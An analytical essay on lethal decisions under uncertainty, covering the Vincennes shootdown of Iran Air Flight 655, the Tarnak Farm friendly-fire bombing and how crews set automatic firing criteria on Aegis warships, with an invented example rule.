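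The rules still required positive identification of an aircraft before a ship could fire, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Two other local instructions made it harder for crews to recognise an airliner as harmless. One required them to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The other, from 1986, warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack by a craft that appeared to behave normally. A crew that took this warning literally could not rule out an aircraft as a threat because it flew like an airliner.

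### The boats and the airliner

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that can track many aircraft at once. The Navy had sent the ship to the Gulf at short notice, mainly to counter Iranian shore-based missiles. Its captain, Will Rogers, knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. Iranian fighters had flown from there during a battle with American ships in April. Rogers had also received warnings of a possible attack over the American holiday weekend of 4 July.

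On the morning of 3 July, Iranian Revolutionary Guard boats were challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. One group fired towards a helicopter from the Vincennes, and the helicopter's crew saw puffs of smoke about 100 yards away. Rogers headed for the boats at high speed with the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery and asked permission to open fire. His superiors first asked him to check that the boats were not leaving. He reported that they were approaching, received permission and opened fire at 06:43 Greenwich Mean Time.

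Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes behind schedule. Its normal route passed almost directly over the fight. The ship's computers recorded the airliner's whole flight, so Fogarty's team could compare the data with the crew's actions.

| Time (GMT) | What the ship's system recorded about the airliner | What the crew did or reported |
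|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet | An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reported a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship told the task force that it intended to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers held his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, a petty officer began reporting a descent |
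| 06:54:05 | 12 miles, more than 12,000 feet | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first of two missiles left the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

The airliner climbed steadily until the missile struck it. Its final speed was 383 knots. That afternoon, the Vincennes reported to its superiors that the aircraft had been descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots and transmitting a military code. The wreckage fell through 7,800 feet about half a minute after the hit. Fogarty thought that one crew member who remembered this figure had confused the altitudes before and after the hit.

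Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire. For most of that time he was watching the boats. One of the ship's two main guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to bring the other to bear that books and equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, he delayed firing, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. But he believed an F-14 could attack without using its radar, and his missiles became less effective inside ten miles.

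### The military code

Both civilian and military aircraft send IFF replies in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The Airbus transmitted Mode III code 6760 from take-off until it was shot down, and the ship's main system recorded no other IFF reply from it. But on a separate small display, the operator responsible for identification saw Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

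The operator had to place an electronic gate over an aircraft to read its code on that display, and the gate did not follow the aircraft as it moved. He set the gate over Bandar Abbas when the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals much further than usual.

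Several people in the room then heard the mistaken "F-14" identification on the internal circuits, and some believed that the ship's intelligence team had confirmed it, though the team denied doing so. An operator labelled the aircraft's symbol "F-14" on the large screen. One officer jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

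The crew checked a timetable of airline flights. Cox (2018), director of the Naval History and Heritage Command, writes in his history *The Fog of War* that they did not find the flight in it because the room was dark, the timetable involved two time zones and the aircraft was late. The crew also had some reason to expect a military aircraft. Of the 150 challenges that American ships in the Gulf had issued in the previous month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

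### The descent that never happened

The false reports that the aircraft was descending are harder to explain. They came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose screen correctly showed its altitude rising. He feared that the officers were forgetting about the aircraft during the gunfight, so he announced its range and altitude at every opportunity, and towards the end he was shouting.

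Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help, and they arrived after the formal hearings had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced of a scenario unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The petty officer was sure an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking F-14 might well descend. Fogarty also offered simpler explanations. The petty officer may have read out only the range, which was falling, and listeners may have mistaken it for altitude, or he may have confused range with altitude.

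Rogers argued that the crew had looked at the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474, but the system then adopted 4131, the number the frigate USS Sides was using for it. A British ship's data link assigned 4474 to a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away. According to Cox, when Rogers asked about 4474, the crew told him the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the friendly aircraft.

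Dotterway's (1992) master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, found support for Rogers's version. She statistically compared the recorded data with what witnesses remembered and concluded that the failure to tell two aircraft apart mattered more than stress. Fogarty's own timeline gives her conclusion some support, because it shows that an operator briefly selected the distant aircraft at 06:52, when it was flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew later reported for the airliner.

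Fogarty, however, found that the two aircraft never shared a track number on the data link at the same time. By his timeline, the system had also dropped the distant aircraft before the petty officer's last reports of a descent. The question remains unsettled because investigators could not recover what Rogers and his two senior officers had selected on their displays. A mix-up over track numbers could explain some of the false reports, and stress could explain the rest.

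Somebody should have caught the error, whatever its cause. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and relied on him to assess the threat, while a less experienced officer took over the usual air-defence post. General George Crist, the regional commander, wrote that this arrangement removed a second check on the reports. The officer beside Rogers had a screen that showed the aircraft climbing, but he told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers was watching a large screen that could not show altitude in real time.

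Crist called Rogers's leadership style "command by negation". It left Rogers more time for the fight with the boats, but he could overrule a mistaken recommendation only if he had some other reason to doubt it.

### Permission and warnings

At 06:51 the Vincennes told the task force headquarters that an F-14 was approaching and asked whether it agreed with the plan to fire. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. The rules allowed Rogers to defend his ship without asking. Less's agreement added little assurance because he had no usable live data link and had to rely on the ship's identification of the aircraft as an F-14. The warning he required was sensible but could not correct that identification.

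The airliner's pilot was unlikely to hear the warnings or know they were meant for him. Fogarty counted five on the military distress frequency and four on the international one. Some of those on the military frequency were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who somehow heard them would have had no reason to think they were for him. Those on the international frequency gave a course and speed but did not clearly identify the aircraft. The pilot was busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers, and Fogarty thought he probably was not listening to that frequency. The Navy ships had only one radio that could reach civilian aircraft, and retuning it could take more than an hour.

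Crowe was harsher, calling the airliner's failure to monitor the frequency "significantly negligent" and blaming Iran for letting it fly into a gunfight. But obeying a warning could be dangerous too. On 8 June a British Airways flight had turned as an American warship directed and nearly collided with another airliner.

Crews on both the Vincennes and the Sides were ordered to point fire-control radar at the airliner. It did not react, which was consistent with an airliner because airliners, unlike fighters, do not usually carry equipment to detect such radar. But to a crew that already believed the aircraft was an F-14, the lack of reaction looked like the behaviour of a determined attacker.

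### The view from USS Sides

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, saw it climbing past 11,000 feet and decided it was not a threat. He told Fogarty's team that the aircraft's path would not bring it close to his ship, that F-14s had little ability to attack ships, that he detected no radar signals and that earlier flights had been harmless. He turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. Some of his crew had recognised the civilian flight and were shouting about it, but the watch officer did not remember hearing them.

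Cox writes that Carlson judged the aircraft to be an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed its Aegis radar gave Rogers better information. The Sides had come under Rogers's tactical control only about three minutes before the shot, and Rogers did not ask for Carlson's opinion.

The comparison shows that a competent officer with less sophisticated equipment could reach the right conclusion in the time available. It is not entirely fair to Rogers, because the aircraft was not flying towards the Sides, Carlson was not fighting boats, and a wrong guess would have been less dangerous for his ship.

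### The Fogarty report and its endorsements

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that no American sailor had been negligent or culpable. He also found that Aegis had worked as designed. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his ship's system. Aegis could not tell an Airbus from an F-14, but its altitude and IFF data were correct, and the people reading them introduced the errors.

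A machine would not necessarily have made a better decision. The ship's automatic identification rule would have labelled an unknown aircraft as an assumed enemy only if it was flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more, so the rule did not apply to the airliner. A person applied the label by following the instruction on aircraft from Iran. A computer programmed with that instruction, and told to fire at anything that kept approaching and ignored warnings, would also have shot down the airliner.

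The officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this one piece of information had settled the question. Even without the F-14 label, he argued, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe listed what he considered the real problems:

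- the fight with the boats
- the take-off from a military airfield
- the direct approach towards the ship
- the lack of electronic signals to identify the aircraft
- the unanswered warnings
- the shortage of time

If Crowe's defence of Rogers is right, even a crew that made no mistakes would probably have shot down the airliner, and responsibility shifts to those who wrote the identification instructions and sent the ship there. Fogarty nevertheless recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but Crist ordered a correction to the instruction to label every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy.

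Crist had also given one officer, whose name is redacted, a mild administrative letter of censure. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, arguing that such letters were supposed to be private and that this one could not be in so public a case. Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci agreed, according to the full set of endorsements released by the U.S. Department of Defense. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that President Ronald Reagan accepted the findings. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his service in command.

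The Navy ended Brindel's career after he failed to prepare the Stark for an attack, and it decorated Rogers after he killed 290 civilians by mistake. These outcomes are consistent if the Navy judges captains by what they reasonably believed and whether they tried to protect their ships, since Rogers had some reason to trust the reports he acted on. But other captains could easily conclude that hesitating was more dangerous to their careers than firing.

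### Critics of the captain

According to Cox, the main criticism of Rogers is that he created the emergency himself. Earlier that morning Rogers had taken the Vincennes 50 miles from its assigned station, and a superior had ordered him back. He turned towards the boats again when his helicopter reported gunfire, which Cox describes as a short burst and probably a warning. The boats were not attacking any merchant ship at the time, and the Vincennes followed them into Iranian territorial waters. When Less gave permission to fire, he did not know where the ship was. Film taken on board shows sailors cheering as if at a football match.

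In 1989, Carlson publicly blamed Rogers's aggressiveness. Some other Navy officers shared this view, including, according to Cox, captains of other ships in the area.

Fogarty's report contains a reply to the first part of the criticism. The rules allowed a ship to pursue attackers into Iranian waters if they remained an imminent threat, and two of the boats had turned towards the American ships. Rogers said that until they turned, he had been prepared to break off. This may justify shooting at the boats, but a captain who speeds towards armed boats can expect some of them to turn and face him. It is also doubtful that the boats still threatened anyone before he approached.

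Crowe had told reporters after the incident that the Vincennes was in international waters. Fogarty found that it had entered Iranian waters, but the Pentagon blacked out this finding when it first published the report. In 1992 *Newsweek* and ABC News accused the government of a cover-up. Crowe denied the charge before a congressional committee but admitted that his original statement about the ship's position was wrong.

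The ship's position affects how much sympathy Rogers deserves for having so little time, since he might have avoided the fight with the boats that distracted him. It does not explain why his crew mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter. Fogarty's judgement that Rogers acted prudently is more convincing for the last minute than for the hour before it.

### The settlement with Iran

Iran accused the United States of shooting down the airliner deliberately, an accusation Fogarty rejected. The US government soon offered compensation to the victims' families, but Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled on whether the shooting was lawful.

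The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million. Of this, $61.8 million went to the families of the 248 Iranians who died, at $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each other victim. The rest settled unrelated banking claims. The United States did not accept legal liability, so the case ended without a ruling on how certain a captain must be before firing at an unidentified aircraft.

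### Research on decisions under stress

Fogarty recommended that the Navy study how stress affects crews on ships with complex electronics, and Crist wanted to use simulated battles to measure how people performed when overloaded. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS).

The researchers built a simplified combat information centre from networked computers. Small teams filled the main air-defence posts, including the captain, the watch officer and the petty officers who identified and reported contacts. They worked through scenarios in which some aircraft were dangerous and others only appeared to be. The researchers varied the number of contacts and how ambiguous they were, then scored the teams' decisions and how members shared information.

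One result was an experimental display designed around the questions officers ask about a contact. It plotted an aircraft's recent altitude as a line, so an officer could quickly see whether it was climbing, and listed the evidence for and against a threat. A captain who suspected an F-14 would also see the reasons to think the aircraft was an airliner. Fogarty had asked for a smaller change, an option to show altitude on the large screen.

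The programme also changed how the Navy trained teams. Instructors taught members to pass on information before anyone asked for it, and leaders to give brief, regular summaries of the situation. In the simulator, teams trained this way performed better than other teams. After an exercise, members reviewed their own communication and their failures to correct one another. On the Vincennes, such habits might have led someone to question the report that the aircraft was descending. However, the experiments could reproduce the workload and confusion of 3 July 1988 better than the fear, because people in a simulator know they are not in danger.

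## The bombing at Tarnak Farm, 2002

On the night of 17 April 2002, an American F-16 pilot over southern Afghanistan saw gunfire below and asked for permission to attack it. An air controller told him to hold fire. Four seconds later the pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, declared self-defence, then dropped a 500-pound bomb. The people firing were Canadian soldiers on an exercise. The bomb killed four of them and injured eight.

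As the pilot of a single aircraft, Schmidt had the same right of self-defence as the captain of a warship. He invoked it just after a controller had told him not to fire, when he could have flown away instead.

### The exchange with the controller

Schmidt was the wingman of Major William Umbach, who led the pair and commanded their squadron, part of the Illinois Air National Guard. Federal judge Scott wrote in *Schmidt v. United States Air Force* (2007) that Schmidt had been an instructor on Navy F-18s and was the squadron's weapons and tactics officer. The two men had been flying for six hours and were on their way to refuel and go home. Their controller was aboard an AWACS, a large radar aircraft that directs other aircraft by radio. An air operations centre in the Gulf region had overall control of the airspace.

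The Canadians were at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda training camp 4.5 kilometres south of Kandahar airfield that coalition troops regularly used as a firing range. One section was moving along a drainage ditch and shooting at targets on the ground, partly with a shoulder-fired anti-tank weapon. A sentry in the airfield's control tower had a radio link to the range, and earlier that night the tower had stopped the firing for 16 minutes while an aircraft came in. But neither the F-16 pilots nor the AWACS crew knew the range existed.

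The times below are in Greenwich Mean Time and come from the Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Chronology of Events* (2002), part of the Canadian military's investigation. The bombing happened at almost two in the morning, Kandahar time.

| Time (GMT) | Event | Seconds since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| About 21:21 | The pilots see firing on the ground and report it | |
| 21:23:34 | Schmidt asks to attack with his 20 mm cannon | About 150 |
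| 21:23:42 | The controller tells the pilots to stand by and passes the request on | 8 |
| 21:23:45 | Umbach reminds Schmidt to make sure the people below are not friendly | 3 |
| 21:24:50 | The Canadians fire their last anti-tank round | 65 |
| 21:25:00 | The controller says "hold fire" and asks for details of the ground fire | 10 |
| 21:25:04 | Schmidt reports men and an artillery piece firing, and declares self-defence | 4 |
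| 21:25:14 | The controller acknowledges his message | 10 |
| 21:25:17 | Umbach reminds Schmidt to check his weapon settings | 3 |
| 21:25:39 | Schmidt releases the bomb | 22 |
| 21:26:01 | The bomb hits the edge of the ditch | 22 |
| 21:26:11 | The controller orders the pilots to disengage: "Friendlies Kandahar" | 10 |

The board's *Visual Timeline Chart* (2002) gives the same sequence, though some times differ by a few seconds. It quotes Schmidt as saying he saw what looked like "a piece of artillery firing at us".

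The controller said "hold fire" 78 seconds after saying "stand by", and Schmidt released the bomb 39 seconds later. The controller had acknowledged the declaration of self-defence 25 seconds before the release, but the chronology records no second instruction to hold fire. The warning about friendly troops came 67 seconds after the declaration and ten seconds after the explosion. News of the explosion had probably not reached the AWACS by then, so somebody may have been close to identifying the Canadians while Schmidt was attacking them.

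Better information from the pilots might have sped this up. Schmidt had tried to mark the position of the gunfire with his aircraft's sensors, but did it incorrectly and had no coordinates to send. The position he gave after the attack was five or six nautical miles from the range. According to Kozaryn (2002), in *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident*, Lieutenant General Michael DeLong, the deputy commander of US forces in the region, told reporters that Schmidt had supplied the details the controller wanted before declaring self-defence. The Canadian board found Schmidt's report incomplete, which is more plausible because he began his attack within four seconds of the request.

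About two minutes after the bomb hit, Schmidt told Umbach that he hoped it had been the right thing to do. Umbach agreed.

### What the rules asked of a pilot under fire

An order to hold fire does not take away the right of self-defence. Fox News' *Friendly Fire Pilot Had Orders Not to Fire, Airman Testifies* reports that a prosecution witness, an F-16 pilot named Milton, indicated at a 2003 hearing that such an order does not apply when a pilot believes he is under attack. If Schmidt was right about the danger, the controller's instruction did not forbid him to respond.

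The response still had to be necessary, and a pilot can often escape ground fire by flying out of its range. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*, Schmidt should have taken evasive action and then stayed at a safe distance until the AWACS crew gave him further instructions. Fox News' *Friendly Fire Bombing Investigator Calls Pilots Reckless* reports that Brigadier General Stephen Sargeant, who helped lead the American investigation, testified that the pilots were above 15,000 feet, out of range of the gunfire, and could have continued on their way. Schmidt instead turned in to attack, which would have brought him closer to any anti-aircraft gun there. After releasing the bomb, he was only 10,550 feet above the ground.

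Schmidt's lawyers answered that he believed the fire was aimed at Umbach, his flight leader. They asked what a pilot who flew away would tell his leader's parents if the enemy then shot the leader down and killed him. But Umbach was flying normally and was in radio contact, so Schmidt could have warned him and both could have left. Their argument would be good if Umbach's aircraft had been damaged or unable to leave.

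A gun left behind might have fired at the next aircraft, and a transport plane was due at Kandahar within minutes. That could be a good reason for an ordinary wartime attack on the gun, but the controller had not approved one. The risk to other aircraft does not show that Schmidt had to drop a bomb to protect himself or Umbach.

### How the two boards judged him

Canada's board of inquiry, led by the retired general Maurice Baril, worked alongside an American-led coalition board, whose joint presidents were Sargeant and a Canadian brigadier general, Marc Dumais. The boards exchanged raw evidence but analysed it separately. The two pilots declined to testify to either board, although Schmidt gave the Canadians limited written answers.

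In its *Executive Summary* (2002), the Canadian board accepted that someone could reasonably have mistaken the exercise for enemy fire at aircraft, as Schmidt first did. But it found that "a longer, more patient look from a safe altitude and range", together with a good knowledge of the airspace and the threat, should have shown him that nobody was attacking the aircraft. The Canadians' weapons could not have hurt the F-16s at the height they had been flying.

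The board also found that the pilots had not followed the normal practice for reacting to a threat, the published procedures or their commander's direction on anti-aircraft fire. It called this a failure of "leadership, airmanship and technique". Its *Detailed Findings* (2002) suggested that expectation had played a large part. Schmidt thought he saw an anti-aircraft weapon where there was only a group of infantry. The petty officer on the Vincennes may have made a similar mistake when he reported that a climbing airliner was descending, but his ship was also fighting gunboats, a distraction Schmidt did not have.

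The coalition board reached much the same conclusion. It blamed the deaths on the pilots' failure to exercise flight discipline, which had led them to break the rules of engagement and use lethal force inappropriately. DeLong refused to give reporters details of its reasoning, so the Canadian report is the better source on why the investigators rejected the claim of self-defence.

Both boards also criticised people outside the cockpits. The coalition board found failings in the pilots' immediate chain of command but said these had contributed to the bombing, not caused it. The Canadian board found that the squadron's planners had needlessly filtered out information about airspace restrictions before it reached the pilots. Neither Schmidt nor the people best placed to correct his mistake knew about the range, and the board thought the attack might have been prevented if anyone on the F-16s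 or the AWACS had known.

### The defence case

Schmidt's lawyers put most of the blame on those failures. Gittins, Moushon and Key (2004), in *Appeal of Nonjudicial Punishment*, wrote that the air operations centre did not know about the exercise, even though it had only two flights of tactical fighters to track over Afghanistan that night. They also complained the AWACS had sent the pilots through the airfield's approach airspace without telling them or the airfield. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Loida, an expert the Air Force had appointed to help the defence, concluded that Schmidt's decision was reasonable for a pilot who knew nothing of the exercise.

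This defence explains well why Schmidt failed to recognise the Canadians, but is less convincing on why he attacked when he did. He knew that he did not know who was below, because Umbach had raised the possibility of friendly troops 79 seconds before Schmidt declared self-defence. The lack of a briefing was also a reason to wait for the controller's answer.

The defence also cited drugs and fatigue. The pilots had taken Dexedrine, an amphetamine, under their commander's standing guidelines, according to a book extract in iMinds' *Friendly Fire* (2016). A medical expert for the defence said that the drug had made Schmidt misjudge how long the firing lasted and act faster than he otherwise would have. His lawyers added that he was tired, had worn night-vision goggles for five hours and was on a mission longer than the Air Force allowed for a lone pilot. The Air Force's summary of the reasons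 for his punishment mentions neither fatigue nor drugs.

These points are a better argument for leniency than for acquittal. Schmidt's lawyers also wanted to show that he acted with reasonable speed, but if the drug made him act too quickly, he acted faster than the situation required. Both claims can hold only if he is judged against a reasonable pilot who is tired and has taken the same drug. Much of the responsibility would then pass to the commanders who planned such long flights and supplied the pills.

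The lawyers also argued that Sargeant's board had studied the wrong threat, anti-aircraft artillery, when Schmidt feared rockets and had seen classified briefings that supported this fear. The Canadians were firing rocket-propelled munitions, and one had gone off 14 seconds before Schmidt declared self-defence. But he mentioned artillery on the recording, so the board had good reason to examine that threat.

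Sargeant gave the most useful evidence for the defence. According to the lawyers, he testified that Schmidt was acting reasonably when he released the bomb, and that Schmidt's mistake was to be in the area at all. A pilot who has flown close to a suspected gun may well be in more danger than one who has stayed away. Sargeant's view resembles the main criticism of Captain Rogers, which was that Rogers had created the emergency in which he had to decide whether to fire.

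### From manslaughter charges to a reprimand

In September 2002 the Air Force charged both pilots. Schmidt's charges included involuntary manslaughter, aggravated assault and dereliction of duty. After a preliminary hearing in January 2003, the hearing officer, Colonel Patrick Rosenow, advised in March against courts martial. Air Force Magazine's *Tarnak Farms Investigator Says No Court-Martial* (2003) noted that his recommendation was not binding.

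The decision lay with Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson, the commander of the Eighth Air Force. In June 2003 he reprimanded Umbach for failures of leadership and said he would support his request to retire. He offered Schmidt non-judicial punishment, a procedure in which a commander decides guilt and imposes a limited penalty without a trial. The Eighth Air Force's *General Carlson's Decisions in Tarnak Farms Cases* (2003) listed three allegations against Schmidt:

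- He failed to make sure that the target was not friendly.
- He ignored his flight leader's direction to make sure of it.
- He failed to stand by when the AWACS told him to.

Schmidt refused the offer and demanded a court martial. Carlson then sent only the dereliction charge to trial and left out the manslaughter and assault charges, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot referred to court-martial*. A year later, after negotiations, Schmidt accepted non-judicial punishment. His civilian lawyer, Charles Gittins, told The Washington Times (2004) that Schmidt had changed his mind because the Air Force agreed to let him serve until he qualified for a pension.

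Carlson heard Schmidt in private for an hour on 1 July 2004 and found him guilty of dereliction of duty. He reprimanded Schmidt and took $5,672 of his pay. He could also have restricted Schmidt's movements for 60 days and confined him to quarters for 30. Schmidt stayed in the National Guard in a non-flying job.

The wording of the reprimand was much harsher than the penalty. Carlson wrote that Schmidt had "flagrantly disregarded a direct order" and ignored the rules of engagement. He also found that Schmidt had rashly decided the target was an enemy position and used self-defence as a pretext to strike it. The finding of pretext went beyond the three allegations of 2003, which concerned carelessness and disobedience. Gittins replied that if Carlson was right, Schmidt had committed murder.

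The timing gives the accusation of pretext some support. Schmidt had asked to attack the same target 90 seconds before he declared self-defence, and he declared it four seconds after the controller told him to hold fire. But the timing also fits an honest mistake, because he may have just seen another anti-tank round. Schmidt's lawyers say that when they asked Sargeant directly, he denied alleging a pretext. Carlson's better argument was that Schmidt should have moved away and waited, which holds whether or not he was sincere.

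The allegation that Schmidt ignored his flight leader is doubtful too. Umbach said "Let's just make sure it's not friendlies, that's all", and later stated that he had not meant this as an order. According to the defence, Carlson had reprimanded Umbach for giving Schmidt "no direction", which is hard to reconcile with punishing Schmidt for failing to follow Umbach's direction. After his remark about friendlies, Umbach also helped the attack by giving a reminder about the weapon settings.

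The Air Force posted the reprimand online, and Schmidt sued, arguing that this violated his privacy. Judge Scott ruled against him in 2007, reasoning that the public had a strong interest in seeing how the government held its pilot accountable.

### Self-defence after a refusal

Schmidt needed approval to attack the source of the gunfire as a target, but not to defend himself against it. By declaring self-defence, he could lawfully bomb without the approval he had been waiting for, provided he really believed that he or Umbach was under attack, the belief was reasonable and force was necessary. The controller could not check from the AWACS whether these conditions were met.

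Armed forces could close this gap by requiring pilots to obey a refusal even when they believe they are under attack. A pilot who really was under fire might then die while the controller passed messages to the operations centre, which took more than a minute at Tarnak Farm. The American rules leave the immediate decision to the pilot, so the main outside limit on a mistaken or dishonest claim of self-defence is a review afterwards.

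The review of the Tarnak Farm bombing had good evidence, because the aircraft's recordings let investigators time the exchange to the second even though the pilots would not testify. But it took more than two years and ended in a negotiated procedure behind closed doors, so no court martial decided whether Schmidt's belief was reasonable. A review held after people have died can protect others only if it changes what later pilots do.

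Major Michael Taylor, an Air Force lawyer, advised in 2003 that the disciplinary documents could be published, partly to deter similar behaviour. Colonel David Nichols, a former combat commander, warned in a statement for the defence that punishing an honest mistake would make pilots hesitate when they were in real danger. Both could be right, because a pilot who has read the reprimand may take longer to identify a target. That delay would be an improvement above 15,000 feet but might be fatal for a pilot flying low over a real anti-aircraft gun.

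The Navy had decorated Rogers after a mistake that killed 290 people, while the Air Force ended Schmidt's flying career over one that killed four. Gittins said the Air Force wanted to placate Canada, and the victims' coming from a close ally may well have affected how it handled the case. But other, better reasons also justify treating the two men differently. Rogers had told his superior that he intended to fire, and the superior had agreed. Rogers also had much less chance of escaping by then, because a warship at 30 knots covers one nautical mile in two minutes, while a fighter at 480 knots covers 16.

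Schmidt could have spent the 67 seconds before the controller's warning flying away from the gunfire. Once a missile is on its way to a ship, the captain has to shoot it down, decoy it or take the hit. But a captain can sometimes withdraw earlier, as Rogers might have done before he closed with the Iranian boats, and a pilot cannot always outrun a missile already in the air.

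## Automatic fire on warships: Aegis and Phalanx

A captain with only seconds to launch an interceptor cannot weigh much evidence, but can decide beforehand what the ship will shoot at. The crew enters the captain's criteria into a computer, the captain activates them when an attack seems likely, and the computer fires at whatever meets them. This gives the captain weeks to think, but the captain has to decide without knowing which missile or aircraft will appear.

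The US Navy has two well-known systems that can fire automatically. Aegis launches missiles at targets many miles away, while Phalanx is a gun that shoots at incoming missiles within two miles of the ship.

### The four settings of Aegis

The main radar on an Aegis ship such as the Vincennes searches for targets, tracks more than 100 of them and guides missiles at the same time, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). A computer called Command and Decision compares each object the radar is tracking with the crew's criteria and can then pass a target to the ship's interceptor missiles.

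Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, describes four settings:

- **Manual:** a person chooses the track, and the crew prepares the shot and fires.
- **Semi-Auto:** the computer prepares part of the shot, and a person decides whether to fire.
- **Auto SM:** the computer does more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile leaves.
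- **Auto-Special:** the computer fires at any track that meets the criteria, unless someone stops it.

In a simulation, the crew launched a missile in well under a minute on the manual setting. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and in Auto-Special the missiles launched within a few seconds. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the centre, told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two missiles. But when several missiles arrive from different directions, a watch of ten or twelve people may already be directing fighters and shooting at patrol boats, and they can miss an incoming missile.

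The crew also has a physical key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, which must be turned to green before any of the ship's weapons can fire, on any setting. During the Auto-Special demonstration, the watch officer left the key at red until the target was on the screen, turned it to green for the shot and then turned it back. He had in effect approved one engagement, which the computer carried out. In a large attack he would have to leave the key at green, and the computer could then fire at targets that nobody had examined individually.

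Crews seem to use Auto-Special rarely. In *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for the Naval War College, Navy commander Montgomery (2019) writes that the Navy deliberately requires a human step before Aegis fires. Galluch said he had spent months at a time in the Gulf with no automatic criteria active, though a set was tested and ready.

### How the crew writes the criteria

The Navy calls each set of criteria a doctrine statement. Each statement is an if-then rule based on a track's range, bearing, height, speed, course and IFF reply, and on how the crew or the computer has identified it. If a track satisfies the rule, Aegis takes the action the rule specifies.

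Work on the rules starts months before a deployment. A board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the mission and possible enemies' weapons, then recommends rules to the captain. Some rules are for ordinary conditions, when the crew has time to evaluate each contact. Others are for attacks large enough to overwhelm the crew, and the captain can activate a whole group of these with one button. When the ship arrives in the region, the crew runs the rules with the firing key off to see whether local traffic would trigger any of them.

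Only the captain, or a watch officer authorised in the captain's written orders, may activate the rules. The arrangement resembles the captain's standing instructions on when the watch officer may fire without calling the captain. But a watch officer can hesitate or ask a question if something about a contact seems odd, whereas the computer will fire if the contact meets the criteria.

### One rule and three contacts

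Ships' actual rules are secret, so the numbers in this example are invented. A destroyer is patrolling with a hostile coast to the north-west, and its captain has activated an Auto-Special rule against low-flying missiles. The computer fires only if a track meets all six conditions.

| Condition | The rule | Sea-skimming missile | Airliner | Friendly jet with a broken transponder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
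| Range | 20 nautical miles or less | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Bearing from the ship | 270° to 360° | 310° | 320° | 340° |
| Height | Below 1,000 feet | 30 feet | 12,000 feet | 200 feet |
| Speed | Above 450 knots | 600 knots | 380 knots | 480 knots |
| Course | Towards the ship | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IFF | No friendly military reply | No reply | Civilian reply only | No reply |
| **Result** | | **Fires** | **Does not fire** | **Fires** |

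The missile is the target the captain had in mind. It comes over the horizon about 19 miles away, already within the range limit, and the ship launches an interceptor seconds later.

The airliner is too high and too slow for the ship to fire at it. Its IFF reply does not protect it, because a civilian transponder does not send the military code. Iran Air Flight 655 was also too high and too slow for this rule, and Scharre argues that a ship with well-written criteria would not have fired at it. But a captain worried about other threats might remove the height limit to catch missiles that dive from high altitude and lower the minimum speed to 300 knots to catch slow drones, and the ship would then fire at the airliner.

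The friendly jet meets every condition. The computer cannot distinguish it from a missile by its height, speed, course and silence, but people have several chances to save it. At 200 feet, the jet comes over the horizon about 29 miles away, which gives the crew just over a minute before it reaches 20 miles. Somebody could call the pilot or ask the aircraft carrier whether one of its jets is returning. If the captain had added a condition that spares tracks labelled friendly, an operator could protect the jet by changing its label.

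The watch officer could also turn the key to red, but this would disable every weapon on the ship, including those needed against a real missile. After the launch, the crew could still order the interceptor to destroy itself, as Galluch's crew did in one simulation. If the interceptor averaged 1,200 knots, they would have about 43 seconds to recognise the mistake. In a large attack, the same few people would also be watching many other tracks.

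A captain who foresees this problem could leave a gap in the bearings for returning aircraft, but an enemy who discovered the gap could send a missile through it. Raising the minimum speed to 550 knots would spare this jet but not a faster one, and would leave little margin for detecting a 600-knot missile.

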